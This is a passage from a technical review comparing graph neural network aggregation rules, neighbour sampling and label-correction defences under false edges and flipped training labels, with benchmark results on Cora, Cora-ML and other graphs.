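With many false edges, the results of these rules still drift. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains this by treating aggregation as minimising a penalty on the distance $y$ between the vectors at the two ends of each edge. GCN corresponds to the penalty $y^2$, whose slope is $2y$, so a neighbour pulls harder the further away it is. The soft median and soft medoid approximately correspond to the penalty $y$, whose slope is always 1. An outlier then pulls no harder than any other neighbour, but the pulls of many outliers still add up.

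Their rule, RUNG, uses a penalty that flattens out:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma}& y<\gamma\\[4pt]\dfrac{\gamma}{2}& y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

Its slope is $1-y/\gamma$ up to the threshold $\gamma$ and zero beyond it. With $\gamma=3$, a neighbour at distance 0.3 pulls with strength 0.9, one at distance 1.5 with 0.5, and one at distance 8 not at all. The corresponding update at node $i$ is

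$$f_i\leftarrow\frac{\sum_{j\in N(i)}W_{ij}\,f_j/\sqrt{d_id_j}+\lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_{j\in N(i)}W_{ij}/d_i+\lambda},\qquad W_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\frac1{y_{ij}}-\frac1\gamma\Big).$$

$d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the distance between $f_i/\sqrt{d_i}$ and $f_j/\sqrt{d_j}$, and $f_i^{(0)}$ is a vector the network computes from the node's own features. The constant $\lambda$ controls how close the result stays to $f_i^{(0)}$. RUNG thus compares each neighbour with the node itself, whereas a median compares the inputs with one another.

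In a simulation, Hou and colleagues mixed points around (0, 0) with outliers around (8, 8). As the share of outliers rose, their estimate stayed near the true centre up to the best possible breakdown point, while the estimate with the penalty $y$ moved towards the outliers. Each of the ten aggregation steps takes time proportional to the numbers of nodes and edges, as in GCN, but with a larger constant factor.

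Defences against false edges normally make training slower. Ai, Zhu and colleagues compared six other defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, and all six trained at less than half of GCN's speed.

### Results against false edges

GCN is very sensitive to false edges. When Chen and colleagues tried every possible single-edge change at each node, adding one edge could change the prediction at 80% of nodes on Cora and 85% on Citeseer, while deleting one could do so at only 14%. They then scored each network by its accuracy under one to five changed edges, giving more weight to larger numbers of changes, with a maximum score of 15. Under attacks on a node's own edges on Cora, the median GCN scored 4.59, compared with 2.05 for GCN. Its clean accuracy there was no lower (87.0%, compared with 86.6% for GCN).

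The soft medoid lost some clean accuracy as it became more robust. In 2020 experiments on Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues scored each model by summing the share of nodes with correct and provably stable predictions over many combinations of added and deleted edges. GCN scored 1.84 and GAT 1.26. The soft medoid scored 4.31 at $T=1$, with 82.3% clean accuracy, and 5.60 at $T=0.2$, with 77.0%. At $T=50$ it scored 1.86, about the same as GCN, despite its breakdown point. The results at $T=1$ and $T=0.2$ also relied on a preprocessing step that gives each node more neighbours, because a robust rule can't separate good inputs from bad when it has only a few. Without the soft medoid, that step raised the score only to 1.98.

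These figures should be read with caution because an attacker can adapt to a defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) designed a separate attack for each of seven popular defences. All seven were less robust than their original papers had reported, and an undefended GCN outperformed some of them.

Hou and colleagues followed this approach and attacked each network directly. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora-ML when the attacker can change a given share of all edges. The plain classifier ignores the edges, so the attack can't affect it.

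| Network | No attack | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 |
| GAT | 83.5 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| Soft median | 85.0 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 58.1 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 65.1 |
| Plain classifier | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The soft median stays six to ten points ahead of GCN, but by 40% it is only 1.4 points ahead of GAT and well below the plain classifier. RUNG is more robust. When the attacker targeted single nodes and could change twice as many edges as the node had, the soft median fell to 8.7%, while RUNG kept 69.3%.

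### Breakdown points and wrong labels

A breakdown point of one half is a guarantee about the vectors that enter an aggregation step. It does not cover the labels in the loss, so it does not imply that the network tolerates wrong labels on half of its training nodes.

We can make this exact with the linear model from earlier. Suppose a network twice replaces each node's features with the median over its neighbourhood, then fits a linear classifier by ridge regression. The resulting features $\hat X_R$ replace $\hat X$ in the influence matrix $Q$, but the test scores are still $QY_L$, a weighted sum of the labels, so the network has no majority rule for labels even though it is robust to bad neighbours.

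Even a perfect aggregator could not correct the training labels. If it gave all nodes of a class exactly the same vector, the network would have to predict the same probabilities for the whole class. The loss would be lowest when these probabilities matched the proportions of recorded labels among the class's training nodes, so the prediction would be right if the true class were the most common of those labels.

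That would be a large improvement against random errors. With 20 labels per class and 30% pair flips, the wrong label would win in only about 3% of cases, whereas GCN lost 15 points of accuracy on Cora at this rate. But an attacker could make it misclassify every node in a class by flipping 11 of that class's 20 labels to the same wrong class, which is less than 8% of Cora's 140 training labels.

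A majority vote can guarantee robustness to flipped labels only if the voting models were trained on different labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, divide the training labels into separate groups and train one model on each, so a flipped label can change only one vote. If 50 of 80 models choose class A and 29 choose B, ten flips cannot change the result. However, each model trains on very few labels. On Cora-ML, a plain split into 80 groups reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%, so Gosch and colleagues add artificial labels to each group.

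Medians can also combine training updates, for example when several participants train one model together. A wrong label changes an update, so here the median acts on the corrupted quantity. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) found that carefully chosen flips still lowered accuracy under a coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean on two image datasets, even though the attack targeted the ordinary mean. Random flips did less damage. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) argues that the weighted mean is robust when participants exchange messages directly. Neither result carries over to medians over graph neighbours, but the first shows that a median does not always protect against flipped labels.

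### How robust aggregation could help or hurt

The perfect aggregator suggests how a real one might help. If a node has a few neighbours from other classes, a median or RUNG can discard their vectors. This would have the same indirect benefit as attention that ignores such neighbours, without having to learn from the labels which ones to ignore. More uniform features within a class would also make single wrong labels harder to memorise, as dense neighbourhoods seem to do.

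Robust aggregation should help most where neighbourhoods are large enough to have a clear majority and mixed enough to contain neighbours worth discarding. It offers little benefit on Cora, where nodes have about four neighbours on average and most neighbourhoods contain a single class.

There are also several ways in which these rules could do harm:

- A medoid may concentrate the influence on a prediction in fewer labels, as noted earlier.
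- In the soft medoid and soft median, the network multiplies the vectors by learned weights before it compares them. Wrong labels can therefore change which neighbours the rule treats as outliers, just as they can distort GAT's attention.
- In a heterophilous graph, the neighbours that a robust rule discards may be the informative ones. Hou and colleagues tested RUNG mainly on homophilous graphs and list this as a limitation.
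- A strict rule can lower clean accuracy. A hard medoid scored 72.4% on clean Cora-ML in the 2020 experiments, about ten points below GCN, and would have to lose ten points less under label flips just to draw level.

In a single coordinate, a median passes back the same total training signal from a wrong label as a mean does, but through fewer inputs. A mean of $n$ inputs passes $1/n$ of the signal back through each, while a median of an odd number of inputs passes all of it through the middle one.

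A defence against one kind of corrupted input may not protect against another. Geisler and colleagues found in 2020 that the settings that made the soft medoid more robust to false edges made it less robust than GCN to altered node features. This is a reason to test whether it helps against corrupted labels before assuming that it does.

### Tests under label flips

No published test seems to compare a median, trimmed-mean, soft-medoid, soft-median or RUNG network with GCN and GAT under label flips, at any corruption rate. The graph-specific defences in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues correct the loss or the labels, change the order of training, or add a further training objective. None of them changes the aggregation to a median or medoid. In 2026, Bissessur and colleagues described defences against label poisoning as scarce, and the defences they chose for comparison don't include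 a robust aggregator either.

The nearest evidence concerns AblationGCN, a defence with provable robustness to altered features that Scholten and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its method, randomised message interception, deletes edges and masks whole nodes at random, repeats this many times, and takes the most common prediction. A bad node's message therefore often fails to arrive. Like a median, the method is meant to limit what a few bad neighbours can do, but it does so by random deletion and voting.

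Lingam and colleagues reasoned that a wrong label is an extreme case of a corrupted feature and tested AblationGCN under two attacks on the training labels. The table compares the percentage accuracy of AblationGCN and an undefended network, apparently GCN, on Cora-ML under each attack.

| Attack and network | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class linear, AblationGCN | 71.8 | 66.3 | 59.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |
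| Two-class linear, undefended | 76.6 | 69.5 | 59.8 | 55.6 | 47.5 |
| LafAK, AblationGCN | 71.6 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
| LafAK, undefended | 76.4 | 74.0 | 67.5 | 63.5 | 52.8 |

AblationGCN was never ahead. It was level once, at 15% under the linear attack, and otherwise trailed by one to six points.

The linear attack with a 30% budget lowered AblationGCN's accuracy by 33 points from a clean 79.2%. The drop was 32 points on Citeseer and 30 on Pubmed, where a 5% budget was enough to lower accuracy by 11 points. The vote offers no protection here because every vote comes from the same trained network, which has fitted all the wrong labels. In the method of Gosch and colleagues, by contrast, most of the voting models are not trained on a given wrong label.

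This result is evidence against the idea that a model robust to bad neighbours is also robust to bad labels. It may not hold for medians, which change the smoothed features in a different way. It also covers only label flips chosen by an attacker, and a median might still help against random flips.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The soft medoid becomes an ordinary average at a very high temperature, so an experimenter could isolate the effect of aggregation by training the same GCN at several temperatures, from very high down to 0.2, and leaving everything else unchanged. For RUNG, the right control is APPNP, the network that spreads class scores by PageRank, because RUNG with the penalty $y^2$ is exactly APPNP. A comparison with GCN alone would mix the effect of the robust penalty with that of a wider neighbourhood. The trimmed mean would need an $\alpha$ well below 0.45,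 or it would duplicate the median.

The comparison would also include GCN and GAT of similar size. All networks should train on the same flipped labels, with uniform and pair flips from 0% to 50% and chosen flips from 5% to 30%, on at least one sparse, one dense and one heterophilous graph. They should also have corrupted validation labels and the same number of tuning trials. Using the same flips lets the experimenter compare the networks run by run, which removes much of the variation between runs.

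The attack should also be tailored to the defence. For a rule that acts on the raw features, the attacker only has to compute the influence matrix from $\hat X_R$ instead of GCN's smoothed features, then select the flips as before. For rules that depend on learned weights, the attacker could first train the network on clean labels and then hold its neighbour weights fixed.

The robust rule protects against wrong labels only if its lead over its control grows with the corruption rate. Recording how many wrong training labels each network reproduces would help explain the result, since a rule that works by making features more uniform should also reduce memorisation.

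## Separate weights for the node itself, and sampling of neighbours

GraphSAGE differs from GCN in two ways unrelated to medians. It multiplies a node's own vector and the average of its neighbours' vectors by different weight matrices, and it can draw a random sample of neighbours at each training step. Several experiments have tested the separate weights under wrong labels, but the evidence on sampling is almost entirely indirect.

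### How separate weights change a label's influence

The linear model from earlier shows the difference. Let $\bar x_i$ be the average of the neighbours' features, and suppose every node has $d$ neighbours. A linear GCN with one layer and plain averages classifies node $i$ from the vector $(x_i+d\,\bar x_i)/(d+1)$. The influence of a labelled node $l$ on a test node $u$ then depends mainly on the dot product

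$$K^{\text{GCN}}_{ul}=\frac{x_u\!\cdot x_l+d^2\,\bar x_u\!\cdot\bar x_l+d\,(x_u\!\cdot\bar x_l+\bar x_u\!\cdot x_l)}{(d+1)^2}.$$

GraphSAGE keeps the two vectors side by side, which gives

$$K^{\text{SAGE}}_{ul}=x_u\!\cdot x_l+\bar x_u\!\cdot\bar x_l .$$

The terms in brackets, which only GCN has, compare one node's own words with the words of the other node's neighbours. If $u$ and $l$ are linked, $x_l$ is part of the average $\bar x_u$, so these terms are positive even when the two papers have no words in common. In GraphSAGE, a wrong label affects a linked paper only to the extent that the two papers, or their neighbourhoods, use similar words. Training can also shrink the neighbour weights if the neighbours' features are poor predictors of the class.

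The separate weights also make it easier to memorise wrong labels. With Cora's 1,433 features and 16 hidden units, the first layer has 45,856 weights in GraphSAGE and 22,928 in GCN. In a dense graph, averaging over neighbours makes the vectors too similar for GCN to memorise individual errors easily, but GraphSAGE also uses each node's own features, which can distinguish a mislabelled node from the others. Separate weights should therefore help in heterophilic graphs and hurt where labels are few or neighbourhoods are dense.

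### Ten graphs and six kinds of error

The broadest comparison is BeGIN, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built for instance-dependent noise. Six of its graphs are homophilic: the citation network Cora-ML, Wikipedia pages on computer science (WikiCS), and four networks of Amazon products or books. These have 2,995 to 76,875 nodes each. The other four are heterophilic, and each contains 187 to 265 web pages from the computer science department of one American university. On average, only 7% to 16% of a page's neighbours belong to its own class.

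Two of the six kinds of error are uniform and pair flips. Three more come from formulas that give each node $i$ a probability $T_i(c)$ for every class $c$:

- For topology errors, $T_i(c)$ is the share of node $i$'s personalised PageRank that falls on nodes of class $c$, with a 90% chance of jumping back to $i$ at each step.
- For feature errors, $T_i(c)$ is proportional to the cosine similarity between the node's features and the average features of class $c$.
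- For confidence errors, $T_i(c)$ is the probability that a trained GNN gives to class $c$.

The benchmark then selects nodes in proportion to $1-T_i(y_i)$ and draws each new label from the remaining probabilities. For example, a node with probabilities of 0.6 for its true class A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C has a selection weight of 0.4. If it is selected, its new label is B three times out of four.

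The sixth kind of error comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Kim and colleagues asked it to classify every node twice, once with a short explanation and once without. Asking for an explanation raised the error rate on nine of the ten graphs. They kept the explained answer where both answers were wrong and used the true label everywhere else. The corruption rates run from 24.6% on the Texas graph to 57.5% on Children, a network of children's books. On each graph, the other five kinds of error use the same rate as this one.

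On the Children dataset, which has 24 classes and about 46,000 training labels, accuracy depends heavily on the kind of label error. Uniform flips of 57.5%, far below their 96% limit, lower GCN's accuracy only from 46.0% to 43.3%. Pair flips at the same rate exceed their 50% limit, and accuracy falls to 10.3% for GCN, 9.4% for GAT and 12.0% for GraphSAGE.

### Errors made by a language model

On average across the five homophilic graphs other than Children, the language model's errors harmed every network more than any other kind of error at the same corruption rates. Some individual graphs were exceptions. On Cora-ML, for example, pair flips harmed GraphSAGE more. On History, a graph of history books with 32.2% of labels wrong, GCN scored 82.3% under uniform flips and 66.6% under the language model's errors.

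To find the reason, Kim and colleagues generated ten sets of wrong labels for Cora-ML. Uniform flips changed the labels of different nodes each time, whereas the language model kept mislabelling the same ones. Across the topology, feature and language-model errors, accuracy was also lower when nodes from a class were mislabelled as only a few other classes. Ambiguous nodes alone don't explain the damage, because confidence errors fall most heavily on nodes that are hard for a GNN to classify, yet did much less harm.

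The scores suggest that the networks learn to imitate the labeller. On History, 67.8% of the labels are correct, and GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and a classifier that ignores edges (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) all score between 64.7% and 66.6%. On each of the six homophilic graphs, the best of these four scores within about five points of the share of correct labels. If similar books consistently receive the same wrong label, the training data contain a false rule that the networks can learn. Extra labels from the same source then reinforce the rule, and no choice of neighbour weights can reveal that it is wrong.

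### GraphSAGE's lead and its losses

Kim and colleagues conclude that separate parameters for the central node can make a GNN significantly more robust, because fewer errors spread through aggregation. Their evidence is mostly accuracy under corrupted labels. The table also gives each network's clean accuracy, in percent, averaged from the scores on individual graphs. For GCN on clean heterophilic graphs, the printed average is 53.3%, but the four scores average 50.6%. Losses are in whole percentage points.

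| Network | Homophilic, clean | Homophilic, language-model errors | Loss | Heterophilic, clean | Heterophilic, language-model errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 68.4 | 56.5 | 12 | 76.4 | 56.0 | 20 |
| GCN | 73.5 | 60.5 | 13 | 50.6 | 38.2 | 12 |
| GAT | 72.0 | 59.9 | 12 | 51.3 | 27.6 | 24 |
| GraphSAGE | 75.5 | 61.0 | 15 | 77.8 | 57.7 | 20 |

On the heterophilic graphs, GraphSAGE leads GCN by 27 points with correct labels, and the lead shrinks to 19.5 points with the language model's errors. The MLP comes within two points of GraphSAGE in both cases, so most of GraphSAGE's advantage over GCN comes from being able to rely on a page's own text. GCN had much less accuracy to lose, so its small loss is not evidence of robustness. GAT starts from almost the same accuracy as GCN and loses twice as much.

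GraphSAGE is still the better choice for such graphs. It beats GCN by at least 16 points and GAT by at least 15 under each of the six kinds of error. Each graph has only about 37 to 53 test pages, so one page accounts for two or three points, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

On the homophilic graphs, GraphSAGE's half-point lead over GCN under the language model's errors comes almost entirely from Children. Without that graph, GAT averages 65.6%, GraphSAGE 65.3% and GCN 65.2%. GAT also scores an oddly constant 32% or so on Children with clean labels and with four of the six kinds of error, possibly because it predicts the same class for almost every node.

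The corruption rate for Children is too high for pair flips, so leaving it out also makes all six kinds of error comparable. The next table shows the average number of points each network loses on the other five homophilic graphs.

| Kind of error | MLP | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Pair flips | 9.7 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Topology | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
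| Features | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Confidence | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Language model | 12.2 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 15.4 |

GraphSAGE loses more than GCN and GAT in every row. On this evidence, separate weights make GraphSAGE more accurate on heterophilic graphs but no more resistant to wrong labels, and on homophilic graphs they seem to make it less resistant.

The losses under uniform flips fit the idea that GraphSAGE memorises more when labels are scarce. On WikiCS, which has about 600 training labels, GraphSAGE loses 8.4 points and GCN loses 3.9. On Cora-ML, which has about 1,500, they lose 13.4 and 3.2. Both networks lose about five points or less on the other four homophilic graphs, which have more than 14,000 training labels each.

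The way the networks were tuned may exaggerate these differences. Kim and colleagues tuned every network on every graph with the language model's errors in the labels. If they reused those settings for the other runs, the settings may have suited some networks poorly on clean labels or uniform flips.

BeGIN also includes defences that correct the loss, the labels or the graph. Among the methods that could run on all ten graphs, plain GraphSAGE had the highest average under the language model's errors, at 59.7%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the defences, because they used GCN as their base network and so shared its weakness on heterophilic graphs. On homophilic graphs alone, the best defence averaged 62.9%, about two points above GraphSAGE on the same graphs.

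### GraphSAGE as random flips increase

BeGIN's main comparison uses a single corruption rate per graph, so it can't show where a network starts to fail, but its appendix adds two nearby rates. On Cora-ML, uniform label flips at rates of 30.6%, 35.6% and 40.3% reduce GCN's accuracy from 87.3% to 84.1%, 82.7% and 80.9%. GraphSAGE's accuracy falls from 87.0% to 73.6%, 68.6% and 63.9%, and at the highest rate it is no better than an MLP's.

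The *EDN* study covers a wider range and uses 16 hidden units for both GCN and GraphSAGE. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Graph and flips | GCN, 5% | GCN, 25% | GCN, 45% | GraphSAGE, 5% | GraphSAGE, 25% | GraphSAGE, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, uniform | 73.9 | 65.6 | 52.5 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 59.6 |
| Citeseer, pair | 74.0 | 64.3 | 47.3 | 76.0 | 68.9 | 49.7 |
| Cora, uniform | 84.7 | 76.5 | 62.3 | 83.1 | 70.7 | 55.3 |
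| Cora, pair | 84.3 | 72.0 | 50.5 | 82.8 | 67.7 | 47.2 |
| Amazon-Photo, uniform | 86.8 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 65.9 |
| Amazon-Photo, pair | 86.7 | 77.0 | 44.2 | 90.4 | 78.0 | 50.8 |

The results for uniform label flips on Amazon-Photo match the prediction for a dense graph. GraphSAGE starts almost four points ahead of GCN, but is behind when 25% of labels are flipped and trails by more than seven points at 45%. On Cora it trails throughout, and the gap grows from under two points to seven.

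The exception is Citeseer, where GraphSAGE's lead under uniform flips grows from two points to seven. A possible reason is that GCN already memorises nearly all wrong labels on this sparse graph, so GraphSAGE's extra weights can do little further harm. That would explain why GraphSAGE does no worse, but not why it does better.

Under pair flips, GraphSAGE stays ahead of GCN on Amazon-Photo, though both lose about 40 points. A dense graph does little to keep GCN from memorising pair flips.

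Kumar and Hemachandra's later experiments on Cora show a smaller gap. At 10% uniform flips, GraphSAGE scored 85.8% and GCN 86.1%. At 50%, GraphSAGE scored 74.4%, about five points below GCN. It fell to 68.7% at 60% flips and 54.9% at 70%, slightly below GAT at both rates. Under pair flips, it stayed within two points of GCN up to 40%. GraphSAGE had 64 hidden units here and GCN had 16, so GraphSAGE's larger size may partly explain its greater loss under uniform flips.

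None of these results covers label flips chosen by an attacker. Bissessur and colleagues counter such flips with a training method called CoLAT, and other researchers address them with proofs that also cover GraphSAGE.

### Why sampling leaves wrong labels in the loss

Sampling changes which neighbours contribute their features to a node's vector, but the loss still includes every labelled node with its recorded label. If a mislabelled paper is missing from a neighbour's sample, that neighbour's vector temporarily omits the paper's correct features, but the network still trains on the paper's wrong label.

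Sampling could still help indirectly, by making wrong labels harder to memorise. In a linear model with squared loss, suppose the network replaces the full average $\bar x_l$ with the average $\hat x_l$ of $k$ randomly chosen neighbours. The expected loss at node $l$ is then

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde y_l-W^\top\hat x_l\|^2=\|\tilde y_l-W^\top\bar x_l\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(W^\top\Sigma_l W),$$

where $\tilde y_l$ is the recorded label written as a vector and $\Sigma_l$ is the covariance of $\hat x_l$ from draw to draw. The first term is the ordinary loss, wrong label included. The second acts as a penalty on large weights for features that vary among the neighbours.

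For example, if a single feature has the values 1, 1, 1 and −1 at a node's four neighbours, the full average is 0.5. A sample of two gives an average of 1 in half the draws and 0 in the other half, and this variation adds a penalty of $0.25\,w^2$ for a weight $w$. The penalty falls to $0.083\,w^2$ with samples of three and to zero with all four neighbours.

This penalty doesn't depend on the label, so it makes wrong and correct labels alike harder to fit. In GraphSAGE, sampling disturbs only the neighbour average, so the network can still memorise a wrong label through the node's own features, which have separate weights.

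The effect also depends on sample size. Hamilton and colleagues' samples of 25 and 10 neighbours would hardly matter on Cora, where nodes have 3.9 neighbours on average, because sampling without replacement would usually include them all. On a graph like Amazon-Photo, with 31 links per node, samples of 10 would leave out most neighbours.

*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) suggests that sampling may explain GraphSAGE's resistance to altered edges and features, because drawing neighbours at random acts as a regulariser. The formula above supports that mechanism in a simple case. But the suggestion concerns corrupted inputs, not labels, and comparing whole architectures can't distinguish the effect of sampling from that of the separate weights.

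### Dropping edges at random

*DropEdge* (2019) introduced a related technique that removes a random share $p$ of all edges in each training epoch and restores them for validation and testing. It is meant to reduce overfitting and over-smoothing, the tendency of all nodes' vectors to become alike in networks with many layers. A variant draws a new set of edges for each layer.

Neighbour sampling caps the number of neighbours, so it mainly affects well-connected nodes, whereas DropEdge also affects nodes with few neighbours. At $p=0.5$, a node with four neighbours keeps two on average and loses all of them in about 6% of epochs. In those epochs the network must classify the node from its own features, because the version of DropEdge in *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) keeps each node's link to itself. As in GraphSAGE, a wrong label is therefore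 still paired with features that identify the node.

The same work lists several related methods. DropNode sets the vectors of randomly chosen nodes to zero, DropAgg stops chosen nodes from receiving messages, and DropGNN does both. All of them reduce the messages passed between nodes, but none removes a label from the loss.

It is doubtful that random dropping makes a network robust even to changes in its edges, which it addresses more directly than label poisoning. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) re-examines DropEdge and reports that it unexpectedly fails to improve this kind of robustness. For label flips chosen by an attacker, the closest evidence is AblationGCN, which deletes edges and masks nodes at random and was never more accurate than the undefended network.

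### Random neighbourhoods as a source of new labels

Random masks can help more if a method uses them to replace labels. *LEGNN* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) first trains a GCN on the recorded labels. It then hides a random share of each node's neighbours, uses the GCN to predict the node's class, and repeats this several times. The likely classes from all rounds become candidate labels for the next stage of training, in which the network also learns to avoid a set of unlikely classes.

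They support the masking with a simplified argument about voting. If each of a node's $p$ neighbours has a wrong label with probability $\alpha$, copying the label of one neighbour gives an error rate of $\alpha$. They put the error rate of a vote at

$$\sum_{j\ge p/2}\binom pj\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{p-j}$$

and state that this is smaller than $\alpha$ as long as $\alpha$ is at most one half. With five neighbours and $\alpha=0.3$, the vote is indeed wrong only 16% of the time. With four neighbours, about the average on Cora, the formula gives 35%, because it counts every tie as an error. Breaking ties at random reduces this to 22%.

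A bigger problem is that the formula describes a single vote among independent neighbours, but repeated masking draws subsets of the same neighbours with the same labels. If three of the five labels are wrong, voting over many random subsets will usually produce the same wrong majority. The predictions also come from one GCN that has trained on all the wrong labels, so they share its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report that LEGNN loses less accuracy than other methods at high corruption rates, but masking is only one part of the method, and the gain may come from training on several candidate labels instead of one.

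No published experiment seems to vary the sample size or the share of dropped edges under label flips, or to compare GraphSAGE with and without sampling. A dense graph such as Amazon-Photo would suit this test. An experimenter could train both standard GraphSAGE and a version with one weight matrix shared by the node and its neighbours, sampling two, five, ten and all neighbours, with the same flipped labels each time. If sampling penalises memorising, the network should reproduce fewer of the wrong training labels when samples are smaller, and the effect should be larger with shared weights.

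## Adding edges and selecting or correcting labels

Medians and sampling change how a network combines neighbours, but every wrong label still counts fully in the loss. Some other defences add edges so that more labels influence each prediction, while others delay, down-weight or replace labels that look wrong. The results depend heavily on the graph. In the 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with half the labels flipped uniformly, NRGNN scored ten points higher than GCN on Cora but nine points lower on Amazon-Photo.

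### How NRGNN adds edges and labels

Dai, Aggarwal and Wang introduced NRGNN in 2021 for graphs with few labels, some of them wrong. It takes the same inputs as GCN (features, edges and recorded labels) and trains three networks together:

1. An edge predictor turns each node into a vector $z_i$ and scores a possible link by the dot product $z_i^\top z_j$. It learns to give existing edges a score near 1 and random unlinked pairs a score near 0.
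2. NRGNN links unlabelled nodes to labelled nodes with similar features, if the predicted score is high enough. A first classifier trains on this larger graph. Where it is very confident about an unlabelled node, its prediction becomes an extra label, called a pseudo-label.
3. NRGNN then links unlabelled nodes to the pseudo-labelled ones as well. A second classifier trains on the recorded labels and the pseudo-labels, and makes the final predictions.

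The edge predictor's loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{edge}}=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(z_i^\top z_j-1)^2+\sum_{(i,j)\in E^-}(z_i^\top z_j)^2,$$

where $E^-$ is the random sample of unlinked pairs. The total loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{final}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{first}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{edge}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{pseudo}}.$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy of the two classifiers on the recorded labels, and the last is the final classifier's cross-entropy on the pseudo-labels.

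An added edge carries features, not labels, between two nodes and makes their smoothed features more alike. Each labelled node therefore gains influence over the unlabelled nodes linked to it, and no single label dominates. In the earlier five-label example, with two classes and 30% of labels wrong, relying equally on five labelled nodes of the right class instead of one lowers the error rate from 30% to 16%. If each of the five has only an 80% chance of belonging to the node's class, the error rate is 28%, slightly lower than with one labelled node of the right class.

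NRGNN reduces the influence of wrong labels but, as Ju and colleagues point out, does not try to identify them. Any confident mistake by its first classifier becomes a new wrong label.

### Choosing which labels to train on

CLNode (2023) keeps the graph as it is and changes when each label enters training. It first trains a GNN on the recorded labels and uses its predictions to fill in the missing ones. It then scores the difficulty of each labelled node. One part of the score is the entropy of the labels around the node,

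$$D_{\text{local}}(i)=-\sum_c q_i(c)\ln q_i(c),$$

where $q_i(c)$ is the share of class $c$ among the node and its neighbours. The other part is high if the node's learned vector looks more like another class than like its recorded one. CLNode sorts the labelled nodes by the combined score, and in epoch $t$ trains on the easiest share

$$g(t)=\min\Big(1,\ \lambda_0+(1-\lambda_0)\frac tT\Big).$$

The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy over the selected nodes. With 140 labels and $\lambda_0=0.25$, training starts with 35 labels and reaches all 140 at epoch $T$. So CLNode delays training on suspicious labels but doesn't remove them, and the network can still memorise them if training continues long after that.

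Entropy alone is a rough guide to label errors. If a node of class A has four neighbours of class A and the wrong label B, the entropy is 0.50. A correctly labelled A node with two neighbours from each class has an entropy of 0.67, so it looks more suspicious than the mislabelled one.

Topological sample selection (2024) uses a similar schedule but measures a node's difficulty by its position in the graph. It estimates how often random walks between nodes of different recorded classes pass through each node. Nodes with high values lie near a class boundary, where it is hard to tell a wrong label from a correct but unusual one. Training starts with nodes far from the boundaries and adds the others later.

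### RTGNN, CP and PIGNN

RTGNN adds edges much as NRGNN does and also sorts the labels. It trains two networks side by side and treats labels with a small loss as correct, because networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. It corrects some of the doubtful labels and gives the rest less weight. Two extra loss terms penalise disagreement between the two networks and between neighbouring nodes. The sorting step is a weak point, because when Ju and colleagues trained a GCN on Amazon-Photo for 50 epochs, the losses of correct and wrong labels overlapped considerably, and the overlap was greater under pair flips.

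CP, the method behind CPGCN, first groups the nodes into clusters without using labels. The network then learns to predict each node's cluster as well as its class, and the loss adds the two cross-entropies with a chosen weight. A wrong label stays in the loss, but flipping a label doesn't change the node's cluster, so predicting the cluster pulls the mislabelled node's vector back towards those of similar nodes.

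PIGNN learns from pairs of nodes. One network uses the edges as initial evidence to estimate whether two nodes belong to the same class, and the classifier's loss includes a term for matching these estimates. Flipped labels do not alter the edges, so this signal stays intact at any corruption rate, but its accuracy depends on how well edges predict whether nodes share a class.

### Results on Cora

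Wang and colleagues tested five of these methods in 2024, flipping the same training and validation labels for each. The table shows their mean percentage accuracy on Cora over ten runs.

| Flips | GCN | NRGNN | RTGNN | CP | CLNode | PIGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 79.2 | 72.3 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 77.5 |
| Uniform 10% | 78.6 | 78.3 | 70.2 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| Uniform 20% | 75.9 | 76.7 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
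| Uniform 30% | 71.1 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Uniform 40% | 67.9 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 63.8 | 66.1 |
| Uniform 50% | 54.4 | 64.9 | 57.7 | 55.0 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Pair 10% | 76.4 | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.9 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| Pair 20% | 73.1 | 75.4 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| Pair 30% | 65.4 | 69.7 | 63.4 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| Pair 40% | 54.0 | 59.0 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Pair 50% | 44.2 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 41.8 |

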